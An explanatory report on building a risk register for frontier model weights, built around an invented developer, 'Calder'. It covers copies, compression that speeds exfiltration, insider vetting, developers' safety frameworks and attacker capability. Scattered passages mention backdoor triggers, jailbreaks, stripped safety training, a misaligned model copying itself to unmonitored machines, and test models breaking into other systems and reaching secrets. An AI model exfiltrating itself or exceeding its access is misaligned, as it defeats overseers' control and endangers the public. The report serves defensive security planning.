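Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also trace how power over one asset gives power, usually weaker, over others. For example, someone who can rewrite the training data at will can influence the finished model but can't choose its weights. Someone who controls one of several data sources can add to the complete dataset without seeing the rest. The weights also retain some of the training data, so someone who can only query the model may still recover parts of that data. If Calder has trained on customers'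 documents, those customers also have a stake in the weights.

The Intel researchers distinguish assets that are valuable in themselves from those that matter because they protect or lead to something else. Their standard example of the second kind is an encryption key. An attacker who has the encrypted weights also needs the key to recover the model, and a modern key is typically 32 bytes long. A limit on outgoing data that might delay theft of the weights for months would let the key through in under a millisecond.

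Calder should therefore keep the row for a lost encrypted copy until the model no longer needs protecting. Suppose a courier mislays a backup disk and Calder can't get it back. Nobody can read the disk today, but if the key leaks in two years' time, whoever has the disk will have the model.

The SL5 draft identifies a less obvious dependency, the chip manufacturer's signing key. The AI chips in the draft's design accept only firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) signed with this key, and the firmware implements all the chip's other protections. An attacker who obtained the key could sign firmware with those protections turned off. Calder's weights therefore depend partly on the key, so it belongs in the register even though Calder has never held it, with the manufacturer listed as its keeper.

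Thiergart and colleagues want each chip to store its encryption keys where the host computer can't access them, and to decrypt data only inside the chip. That would greatly reduce the number of places where readable weights exist. A hardware module for weights has support beyond the task force. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what AI security most needs, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth in importance.

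### What an attack-by-attack analysis can miss

Most existing methods start from a known attack, perhaps one from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of the steps attackers take against AI systems. The analyst asks how someone could carry out that attack on the particular design, then goes through the design again for the next attack.

In the method developed by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, security staff record which asset each flaw affects and how much power it gives an attacker. Separately, someone breaks each known attack down into the minimum powers it requires. The analyst then looks for attacks whose requirements the recorded flaws could together meet, and the researchers have built software that does this matching. When a new attack becomes known, the analyst adds its requirements to the list without having to re-examine the whole product.

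One example is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in its input. The attacker needs both the ability to add to the training data and the ability to alter inputs slightly.

Theft can work the same way. Suppose Calder's storage team finds that any engineer can read an old backup of the weights, but marks the problem as minor because the backup is encrypted. A month later, the team that manages accounts finds that a test account can fetch the key to that backup. It also marks its problem as minor, because the test account can't reach any storage. An attacker who takes over one engineer's laptop and the test account can copy the backup and decrypt it. Someone analysing "theft of the weights from central storage" would find neither flaw, because neither is in central storage.

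An analyst with a complete view of every system could also find the combination by starting from possible attacks, but hardly anyone has that view. One practical advantage of the Intel method is that a hardware specialist can report "this fault lets someone change weights briefly while the model is running" without knowing what an attacker could do with it, and someone else can work that out later.

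The matching can't find an attack nobody has listed or a flaw nobody has noticed. RAND assumed that security experts don't yet know about some attack vectors, particularly among those used by states, so this is a serious limit for Calder.

The method was also designed for people who build products. Its case study is a system that answers employees' questions about a company's internal documents by retrieving relevant passages and having a language model write an answer from them. Because builders of such products usually get their model from someone else, the method has them write down what an attacker might already have done to it and justify their assumptions from its documented history, its producer's reputation or its wide use. Calder, however, produces the model itself, and nearly everything it most wants to protect falls under one of the eight types, model parameters. The method leaves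 each organisation to break the types down for itself.

### Where the weights are

After a few weeks of asking around, Calder replaces its single row with these (again, invented):

| Asset | Copies | Size of each | Location | What unlocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master file | 1 | 2 TB | Central storage | Key A |
| Backup | 1 | 2 TB | Calder's second site | Key A |
| Training checkpoints | 20 | 2 TB | Training cluster | Key A |
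| Fine-tuned variants | 15 | 2 TB | Research cluster | A researcher's login |
| Compressed version | 6 | 0.5 TB | Six data centres of two cloud providers | Key B |
| Customer's copy | 1 | 0.5 TB | A bank's own data centre | The bank's key |
| Tester's copy | 1 | 2 TB | An outside safety-testing firm | The firm's password |
| Keys A and B | 2 | 32 bytes | Key-management system | Administrators' accounts |

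That makes 45 copies of the weights in 12 places. The row for cloud providers counts one copy per data centre, though each centre loads the weights onto many machines.

Checkpoints are snapshots that a developer saves during training so that a crash doesn't wipe out months of work. An early one may be worth little, but one from the last week of training might be nearly as capable as the final model. If Calder saved it before training the model to refuse dangerous requests, a thief wouldn't need to remove the refusals. Calder should therefore list early and late checkpoints in separate rows, rather than rank them all below the master file because they are unfinished.

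A variant fine-tuned for legal work is likely to keep most of the original's other abilities, so it would be nearly as useful to a thief as the master file. Some variants consist only of a small file of changes to the original weights. Such a file would be of little use without the original, so Calder can protect it less strictly.

The compressed version is the easiest to move and the most exposed. The cloud providers keep it encrypted on disk, but a chip has to work on unencrypted numbers, so the weights are unprotected inside the chips whenever a customer asks a question. At the bank, little besides a contract protects the weights. RAND observed that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it. Calder hasn't published anything, but a leak from the bank would have much the same effect.

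The table has no row for the model's answers or for what Calder's researchers know. RAND points out that this knowledge is harder to centralise than weights.

Security-level frameworks deal with copies mainly by reducing their number. If Calder moved everything into central storage or a weight enclave, as the higher levels require, the rows for checkpoints and variants would merge with the row for the master file. Calder would first have to find the copies.

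The SL5 draft lets lower-risk models run outside the enclaves, so Calder would also have to decide whether a compressed or fine-tuned derivative of a covered model is covered. The sensible default is to treat the derivative as covered until tests show that it has lost the dangerous abilities.

### How long a copy takes to leave

The size column matters because limiting outgoing data works as a defence only if the file is large. However, the amount of data a thief has to move may be smaller than the file's size on disk.

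Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how small a thief could make the weights. Developers already compress models, often to a half or a quarter of their original size, but they need the result to run efficiently. A thief can compress the weights further because they don't need that efficiency and can repair the model with some further training after getting it out. They conclude that a thief could compress the weights 16-fold to 100-fold with little loss, which would cut the time needed to send them out from months to days.

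For Calder's model, the transfer times would be:

| Speed | Original, 2 TB | Four-bit version, 0.5 TB | 16-fold, 125 GB | 100-fold, 20 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 1.2 days | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 11.6 days | 1.9 days |

Calder has to judge how far to trust the two right-hand columns. The 16-fold result comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam. Calder's model is more than 600 times as large. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, and suggest that 160-fold might be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters. They base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of what the model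 can still do. Calder should probably treat 16-fold as likely and 100-fold as a possibility it can't rule out.

Shorter transfers also give the defender less time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, and that detection ends the theft. A transfer lasting *T* days then succeeds with probability

(1 − *p*)^*T*.

If Calder has a 1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, a thief who needs 185 days succeeds about 16% of the time, while one who needs 11.6 days succeeds about 89% of the time.

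To set a limit, Calder can work backwards from the delay it wants:

highest safe rate = size of the weights ÷ (compression × delay).

To delay a thief by 90 days, the limit must be about 2.1 megabits a second if the thief can't compress the weights, 129 kilobits a second with 16-fold compression, and 21 kilobits a second with 100-fold compression. Calder's ordinary answers to customers, at a million tokens a second, already use 32 megabits a second.

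Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their bandwidth limit assumes the protected model is much larger than the outputs that cross the boundary, and that a developer needs other controls if it isn't. They suggest keeping outputs small, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. A research lab could manage with that for some time, but a company that sells answers would already find the limit difficult, and much more so if a thief can compress the weights. Calder should at least add a column for the smallest file a thief could plausibly make, and use that number in place of the 2 terabytes.

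Among defences, Brown and colleagues most recommend a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner trace a stolen copy. They found it cheap and reasonably hard to remove. If Calder gave each copy its own pattern and recorded it in the register, it could match a leaked file to its row. That would help Calder close the gap, but not recover the file.

### Matching people to rows

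Thiergart and colleagues link their draft to five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. A developer assigns a level to every position in the company according to its access to covered models and security-critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights.

Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. For the top two levels, the developer also interviews the applicant and their references. Employees' obligations increase with the level. At SenL-3, they report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs, at SenL-4 they give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 some restrictions continue after they leave the job. The developer rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues warn that private vetting is inherently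 limited and that developers may need the government's help.

luiscosio, a Hacker News user who reports having helped with SenL, says the developer labels assets such as weights, training data and test sets by sensitivity, and each label determines who can have access, where the asset can run and what logging it needs. This is compatible with assigning levels to positions, since a position's level could follow from the most sensitive asset it can reach. Either way, the developer needs a good asset register before it can assign the levels.

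At Calder, 80 people can read weights directly. Ten of them look after the master file and would be custodians. The other 70 are researchers with access to the fine-tuned variants. According to the register, these researchers can read 15 complete models nearly as capable as the master, so Calder should either rate them near the top of the scale or remove their access, even though their job titles might suggest SenL-3.

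### How a register fails

Suppose that a year ago, one of those researchers copied a variant to a spare server to meet a deadline, and has since left the company. Nobody thinks of the file as an asset, so nobody mentions it when the analyst asks around. Calder could scan its storage for very large files, but a heavily compressed copy would look like an ordinary dataset. The key-management system's logs might be a better source. Someone could have made a new copy each time a key was used to decrypt the weights, so Calder can ask what happened each time. The logs give Calder a second starting point for checking its work, as NIST advises, but they don't cover the unencrypted variants.

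Calder may also overlook copies that its suppliers hold. The testing firm finished its work in March, and its contract required it to delete the weights. The Intel method would have Calder write down what it assumes about the firm's copy and why, which makes weak reasons easier to notice. For example, "deleted, because the contract required it" is a much weaker entry than "deleted, and our engineer watched". A good reputation is also less reassuring here than it is for a model that Calder gets from someone else, because many outsiders can examine a popular model for signs of tampering, but nobody outside the testing firm can see whether it still has a copy.

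The supplier inventory in the SL5 draft might not reveal such copies either, because the underlying NIST control covers only direct suppliers. If the testing firm hired another company to run its backups, Calder would learn of that company only through the draft's separate requirements, which pass security obligations down to subcontractors and call for checks on more distant suppliers.

Even when Calder knows about every copy, a single row can hide how much they add up to. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 1% at each of 11 places and 10% at the testing firm, and that the risks are independent. An analyst who looks only at central storage will enter 1%. The chance that a thief gets the weights from at least one of the 12 places is

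1 − 0.99¹¹ × 0.9 ≈ 19%.

Sending an engineer to watch the testing firm delete its copy would reduce this by about nine percentage points, while making central storage perfectly secure would reduce it by less than one.

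## Estimating the consequences: who loses what if weights are stolen

Calder now knows where its copies are. To decide how much to spend on guarding them, it also needs to estimate the consequences of a theft, which a typical register records in a single "impact" column. One figure was enough for the bakery's van, because the baker loses roughly what the van is worth and hardly anyone else suffers. With model weights, "impact" could mean the developer's loss, the thief's gain or the harm to everyone else, and these can differ greatly.

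### Three figures instead of one

A thief who copies the weights leaves the original behind, so Calder wouldn't lose the $500 million it spent on training. It would lose business to anyone who could now offer the same model, and it would have to investigate the breach and rebuild its systems. We assume a total loss of $2 billion, made up of $1.4 billion in lost business and $600 million for the investigation and rebuilding.

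For the harm to others, Calder could borrow a sense of scale from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous AI capabilities. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose a theft has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected harm to others is then

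0.2 × $500 billion = $100 billion,

or fifty times Calder's own loss. The $100 billion is an assumption too, and nobody has the data to defend the 20% or any other number in its place. Still, the comparison survives a very large error. At $500 billion a disaster, the harm to others exceeds Calder's loss as long as the chance is above 0.4%.

The thief's gain shouldn't be added to either figure, because part of it is already counted in Calder's loss, as when a customer leaves Calder for the thief. A thief can also do enormous damage while gaining very little, as when an activist posts the weights online and earns nothing. The thief's gain belongs in the estimate of who will attack and how much they will spend.

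### Why someone would steal the weights

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post Banerjee wrote in about an hour, lists the possible motives for theft but cites no evidence. Its arguments are still worth working through because the harm depends heavily on what the thief wants.

The obvious motive for stealing weights is to sell access to the model. Banerjee thinks this would rarely be profitable, because a thief has fewer chips than the developer and no economies of scale. Even if the thief took an unreleased model, the developer could release it at a lower price.

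As a hypothetical example, suppose Calder sells a million tokens a second, or about 31.5 trillion a year, at $50 per million. Running the model costs Calder $20 per million tokens, while a thief with fewer and older chips spends $40. The thief could start selling at $45. But Calder has already paid for training, so it can drop its price to $39 and still cover its running costs, and the thief can't match that without losing money. The thief then gains roughly nothing, while Calder earns $11 less per million tokens, or about $350 million less a year.

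This argument only covers customers the developer is willing to serve, though. People whom Calder has banned, or who want a version that never refuses, can't go back to Calder when it cuts its prices. A thief could charge them more than $40, and they are the customers most likely to do harm.

A thief could also sell the weights. Banerjee guesses that a state might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that they would be worth much if free models are only a few months behind.

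Someone trying to build better AI might want the weights for research. According to Banerjee, the weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it. (A model trained on the developer's internal documents might be an exception, since the thief could question it about them.) A model that the developer uses internally and hasn't released would be more valuable. If such a model made research five times as fast, a country that was behind could steal it and catch up much more easily. But Google thinks the acceleration will come from systems of models built into a company's ways of working (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), so the weights alone would give a thief only part of it.

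States could use a stolen model for surveillance, cyberattacks or weapons development. They have good reason to conceal that they have it, because the developer can plant a hidden passphrase that makes the model give a recognisable answer, then try the passphrase on any service it suspects of running the model. A state that sells access or publishes the weights therefore risks exposure and a diplomatic row, while one that uses the model only inside its own agencies may never be detected.

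For any of these uses, the thief may want to remove the safeguards first. Jeffrey Ladish, who had left Anthropic to run the non-profit Palisade Research, said in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) that his group had stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 is old and fairly weak, but even a hundred times that price wouldn't deter a serious attacker.

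Banerjee also includes activists who would publish the weights on principle, but considers it very unlikely that they could steal them. The last possibility on the list is that a misaligned model copies itself to machines that its developer doesn't monitor.

### What else the thief needs

A thief needs more than the weights to use them. They need some understanding of machine learning, as Nevo said in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. They also need chips with enough memory to hold the model, serving software (which spreads the model across chips and feeds it users' requests), and the small file that converts text into the numbers the model takes as input. Free serving software exists for common architectures, but if Calder's is unusual, a few good engineers would have to adapt the software.

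How much hardware they need depends on the purpose. Suppose that a server with eight AI chips has 800 gigabytes of memory, costs $300,000 and produces 2,000 tokens a second. Calder's compressed version takes up 500 gigabytes, so one server can run it. Matching Calder's million tokens a second would take 500 servers, at a cost of $150 million. Roughly, then:

| Purpose | Servers | Who is likely to suffer most |
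|---|---|---|
| Plan one attack with the safeguards removed | 1 | The public |
| Surveillance or intelligence work | Tens to hundreds | The people and states it targets |
| Speed up a national AI project | Hundreds or more | Rival developers, perhaps everyone |
| Sell access in competition with Calder | About 500 | Calder |
| Publish the weights, or sell the file | None | The public and Calder |

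The uses of stolen weights that would hurt Calder's business most directly tend to need a lot of hardware, but some of the uses that would hurt the public most need one server or none. A shortage of chips therefore protects Calder's revenue better than it protects the public, so Calder shouldn't reduce its $100 billion figure much on the grounds that a thief would struggle to run the model at scale.

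### Harm that never reaches the developer's accounts

A company that asks its own managers what harm a theft would do will mostly hear about harm to the company, which can leave out serious harm to others. According to Ladish, Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which held the forms that people fill in to get a security clearance. The CIA kept its records in a different database, which the hackers didn't get. But some CIA officers were posing as diplomats, and they stood out because the stolen records didn't include them. The US had to pull officers out of posts around the world, a consequence the Office of Personnel Management probably would not have listed in its own risk register.

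Leaving out the harm to others would reverse Calder's decision on whether to move from SL3 to SL4. The move would cost $400 million a year and lower the yearly chance of theft by 8 percentage points. If Calder counts only its own $2 billion loss, it saves 0.08 × $2 billion = $160 million a year, so it shouldn't move. If it also counts the harm to others, the saving is about $8.2 billion a year, twenty times the cost of the move. Even careful, unselfish managers could get this wrong by filling in the register the way companies normally do.

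Ladish thought companies' incentives might get them to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and called the result a tragedy of the commons, because a developer that spent that much would fall behind competitors that didn't.

If a thief who fails at Calder can steal an equally good model from a rival, Calder's security hasn't prevented much harm. Suppose there is a 70% chance of that. Calder should then count only 30% of the harm to others, or $30 billion, and SL4 would still prevent about $2.4 billion of it a year. But if every developer discounts the harm because the others have weak security, they may all keep their security weak, even when everyone would be better off if they improved together. Google similarly expects its own recommendations to have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them.

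The best reply to all this is that some of the harm does come back to the company. Victims can sue, regulators can impose fines, and new laws in California, New York and the EU require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Liability probably can't close the gap by itself, however, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose Calder is worth $20 billion and victims of a disaster would have a 50% chance of proving their case. A theft then exposes Calder to an expected payout of

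0.2 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $2 billion.

That doubles Calder's private loss to $4 billion and the amount SL4 would save it each year to $320 million. Calder still wouldn't adopt SL4. In a $500 billion disaster, the other $480 billion of damage would fall on people who would have nobody left to sue.

### Tying security to what a model can do

Developers' own safety frameworks account for more of the public's loss by using capability thresholds instead of dollar figures. Calder would ask, for example, whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If it could, Calder would have to tighten security whatever the effect on profits, without needing to estimate the cost of a theft.

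Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. Google published version 3.1 of its framework, which also governs the work of Google DeepMind, in April 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) described it in May as still the foundation of its approach. The security requirements in the three texts are:

| Developer | Ability that triggers the requirement | Security named | Main exclusion or condition |
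|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Existing "ASL-3" protections or better | Sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state |
| Anthropic | Replaces the scarce experts needed for novel weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry | No promise to reach SL4 alone |
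| Anthropic | Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Ambitious security research and full internal logging; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry | No promise to reach SL4 alone |
| Google | Severe misuse for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | "Level 2+": SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | State attackers |
| Google | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 | Less if rivals' similar models have weaker security |
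| Google | Fully automates the work of any of its AI research teams | SL4 | The whole field must adopt it |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A list of controls, such as layered defences and outside audits | No class of attacker named |
| OpenAI | "Critical" ability in the same areas | None yet; development halts until OpenAI has specified some | – |

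ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is the safeguards that Anthropic has applied to its more capable models since May 2025. Its security standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted methods. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to having adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company might be unable to carry out the strictest measures alone, and cited RAND's 2024 assessment of SL5.

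Google's levels are also less strict than they appear in the table. Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but explicitly leaves out the lists of controls. It can accept weaker security for any of these models if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Even so, Frontier Risk's newsletter summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes Level 2+ as a stricter requirement for misuse than the previous version's.

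The most useful parts of these texts are the reasons for the exclusions, which are arguments about consequences. Google recommends only Level 2+ for weapons abilities because the people who would gain most from the help have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. Anthropic leaves out the most dangerous insiders for a similar reason. The disaster it has in mind involves many people with access to an unguarded model, and it thinks they are more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals) than through theft.

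Both arguments are weaker than they seem, because the thief and the eventual user can be different people. A capable group could steal the weights and publish or sell them, and then anyone with a server would have the unguarded model. Publication may be unlikely, and Google does mention leaks as a danger, but a single publication would create the situation Anthropic worries about. Nobody could reverse it, whereas a developer can usually fix a jailbreak. The two companies also seem to disagree about how much theft matters for models that can do research. When Anthropic excluded these insiders in 2025, it said its threat models for AI that can automate entry-level research generally didn't depend on theft. Google recommends SL3 for a model that accelerates research because its theft could have lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. The thresholds aren't identical, but Google's position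 seems the safer one for Calder to copy, because a rival state could use an unreleased model.

Google accepts that states might want a model with strong hacking abilities, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from cyberattacks. It concludes that higher security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation. An asset-based analyst would make the same comparison, but Google gives no numbers, so critics who object to its conclusion have no estimate to check.

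OpenAI's text is harder to compare with RAND's levels because it requires defences against "external and internal adversaries" without specifying how capable they might be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised OpenAI for not discussing which threats and actors it planned to withstand and which it didn't. But OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical threshold is stronger than any response that either of the others promises in its table of thresholds. OpenAI soon had to take that commitment seriously. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment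 throughout training.

The main practical weakness of capability thresholds is that developers often can't tell whether a model has reached one. Anthropic found its own thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. A developer that uses thresholds doesn't have to estimate the monetary cost of a disaster, but it still has to decide how dangerous the model is.

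### How the figures change with time

The thief's gain and Calder's loss both shrink quickly as open models (those whose weights anyone can download) catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the frontier. Once a free model is as good as Calder's, few people will pay a thief for a copy, and few of Calder's customers will pay a premium for the original.

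This makes delay more valuable as a commercial defence. With a limit of 1 megabit a second, a thief would need 185 days to copy Calder's 2-terabyte file, by which time free models might well have caught up. With 16-fold compression, the thief would need less than 12 days and would still have most of the four months left.

The harm to others could fall much more slowly. Nevo points out that a better model elsewhere doesn't make a stolen one safe. But if an equally dangerous model were freely available, the theft would add little to the danger, even though the public would be in as much danger as before, or more. Open models might match Calder's at writing and programming within four months but take far longer to match its most dangerous abilities, especially if their developers filter dangerous material out of the training data.

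The harm from a stolen model also depends on society's defences. If the model is good at finding software flaws, defenders can make it less dangerous by using similar models to find and fix the same flaws. Biological defences take much longer to build, which is partly why Google thinks a leak of a model with weapons abilities could be highly damaging.

Calder can put this in its register by giving each figure a half-life, the time it takes to fall by half:

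value after *t* months = value today × ½^(*t* ÷ half-life).

Suppose Calder's loss from a theft halves every four months the theft is delayed, and the harm to others halves every two years. Both rates are guesses, and the second assumes that free models don't soon acquire the same dangerous abilities. After a year, a theft would cost Calder $250 million and do about $71 billion of harm to everyone else. The harm to others would then be more than 280 times Calder's loss, up from 50 times at the start.

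By then Calder may have replaced the model and moved its best security staff to the new one. The company will have little commercial reason to guard the old checkpoints and backups. It should either keep paying to protect them or delete them, and deleting them is usually much cheaper.

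## Estimating who would attack and how likely they are to succeed

In Calder's illustrative figures, a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $100 billion. To calculate the yearly risk, Calder also needs the chance of a theft in a given year. So far it has assumed a 20% chance of a serious attack and, at SL3, a 60% chance that the attack succeeds, which gives a 12% chance of theft. A better estimate has to start with the possible attackers, because a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service differ in how often they would try and how often they would succeed.

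### Named attackers and classes of attacker

The traditional way to fill in the adversary column is to name possible attackers and write down what each would want. Calder's first list might look like this, with RAND's operational capacity classes added:

| Attacker | Likely purpose | Class | Likely first target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | Faster AI research, surveillance, weapons | OC4, perhaps OC5 | Master file, staff |
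| Criminal group | A sale or a ransom | OC3 | Cloud providers' copies |
| Rival company | Catching up cheaply | OC2 or OC3 | Staff, fine-tuned variants |
| Activist | Publication | OC1 or OC2 | The bank's copy |
| Disgruntled researcher | Revenge or money | OC3 | Fine-tuned variants |
| AI system acting without authorisation | Varies; perhaps a side effect of its task | None fits well | Whatever its accounts can reach |

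Naming the attacker helps Calder estimate both how often someone will try to steal the model and what would happen after a theft. An intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself, while an activist would publish it, so the amount of harm could vary greatly depending on who stole it.

A list of named attackers includes only those somebody thought of. Making one also requires knowledge that companies rarely have. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. The same attacker can also run several classes of operation, from a routine phishing email to a years-long OC5 effort, and a single likelihood for that attacker would hide how much the likelihoods of these operations differ.

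Capability classes cover attackers whom nobody has named. RAND's classes are cumulative, so each one has all the abilities of the classes below it, and any attacker falls somewhere on the scale. But the classes leave out motive. Calder can't tell from the label "OC4" whether the attackers want its weights or another company's, how often they will try this year, or what they would do with the model. The security-level method doesn't need this information, because it takes the attacker as given. A register built only from classes would have no entries for likelihood.

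Calder should therefore record both. It can use the names to estimate the number of attempts and the harm, and the classes to estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds.

### People who already have access

RAND's experts disagreed about many kinds of attack, but they generally came to agree that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort. At Calder, 80 people can read the weights. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to take them this year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one tries is

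1 − 0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 7.7%.

If Calder limits access to the ten custodians of the master file, the chance falls to about 1%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but the risk falls roughly in proportion to the number of people with access for any small figure.

Some insiders act for someone else. If an intelligence service bribes a researcher, the attempt would appear in Calder's list twice, under states and under disgruntled employees, but Calder should count it only once. Other insiders don't work for the developer. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had used a vendor's systems to access Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected companies. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one of them had access through a job at a contractor. Calder's count of 80 leaves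 out anyone at its cloud providers, the bank or the testing firm.

Insiders may also have unusually powerful tools. Researchers who evaluate a model often work with a version that lacks the standard safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious employee could use even a well-behaved model to send that model's weights to a foreign government.

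The register also needs a row for AI systems acting without authorisation, because models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' computers in 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78*. OpenAI's agents also reached hundreds of secrets stored in the company's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

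### The record of stolen weights

Counting known thefts is the obvious way to estimate how often they happen. Bengio and colleagues reported that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND had already counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly.

These statements are compatible, because a leak doesn't require a break-in. Meta had given its 2023 model to approved researchers, and somebody posted a copy online. Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the weights leaked through people with authorized access. Calder's nearest equivalents are the copies held by the bank and the testing firm. Counting only break-ins would give zero, while counting every irreversible loss of control would give one or two. The second count is more useful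 to Calder, since a leaked model endangers the public as much as a stolen one.

The breaches that came to light in 2026 do not seem to have reached model weights. The people who got into Mythos used the model, but there was no report that they copied it. In September, somebody was selling Mistral's code. Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code closely resembled material from a May leak and that the company denied it had been hacked again. In October, security testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack by exploiting flaws in third-party products, according to thezvi in *AI #192*. These cases are weak evidence about how often thieves go after weights, but they show that outsiders can get far into AI companies through their suppliers.

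Developers' spending on security is another clue. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News' *Anthropic зупинила навчання ШІ-моделі більш ніж на місяць*. Such a delay is expensive, so Anthropic presumably takes the risk seriously. But the delay doesn't reveal what probability the company had in mind, because a 1% chance of losing $100 billion and a 50% chance of losing $2 billion both give an expected loss of $1 billion and would justify the same delay.

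### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that five developers held weights worth stealing throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025, and that nobody broke in and stole any. That makes 15 developer-years without a theft. If each developer had the same independent chance *p* of a theft each year, the chance of such a clean record would be

(1 − *p*)¹⁵.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

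*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%.

A common statistical shortcut, dividing three by the number of years, gives 20% here. A clean record is therefore consistent with a yearly risk anywhere from zero to almost one in five. At the upper end, the five developers together would lose nearly one model a year on average.

This bound assumes that every theft would have become public. If a theft has a chance *d* of becoming public, the bound rises to 18% ÷ *d*, or 36% if half of all thefts become public. If fewer than about one in six do, the clean record is consistent with a theft from every developer every year.

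*d* is probably low for states. RAND observes that most advanced, persistent attackers stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that estimates based only on detected operations would systematically understate how feasible and how frequent advanced attacks are. Owners may also fail to notice a theft because copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

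The estimate depends about as much on what counts as a theft as on whether thefts are detected. If Calder counts two leaks as thefts over the same 15 developer-years, the upper bound rises from 18% to about 36%, even though the leaks add no information about break-ins. Under either definition, the past may be a poor guide because newer models are worth more to a thief than those of 2023.

### How experts scored the attacks

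With so little data, Calder has to rely partly on expert judgement. RAND's feasibility scores are the most detailed public source, and each score stands for a range of probabilities. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40%, 3 means 40 to 60%, 4 means 60 to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the rows that RAND published in 2024:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
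|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding an additional, less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting the attacker's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Even an amateur has about a 50% chance of successfully exploiting outdated software. A criminal syndicate has at most a 20% chance of getting its own candidate hired, while a leading state's top-priority operation has more than an 80% chance. OC4 attackers are much more likely than OC3 attackers to succeed in exploiting extra copies of the weights, so Calder has good reason to worry about the spare files in its register.

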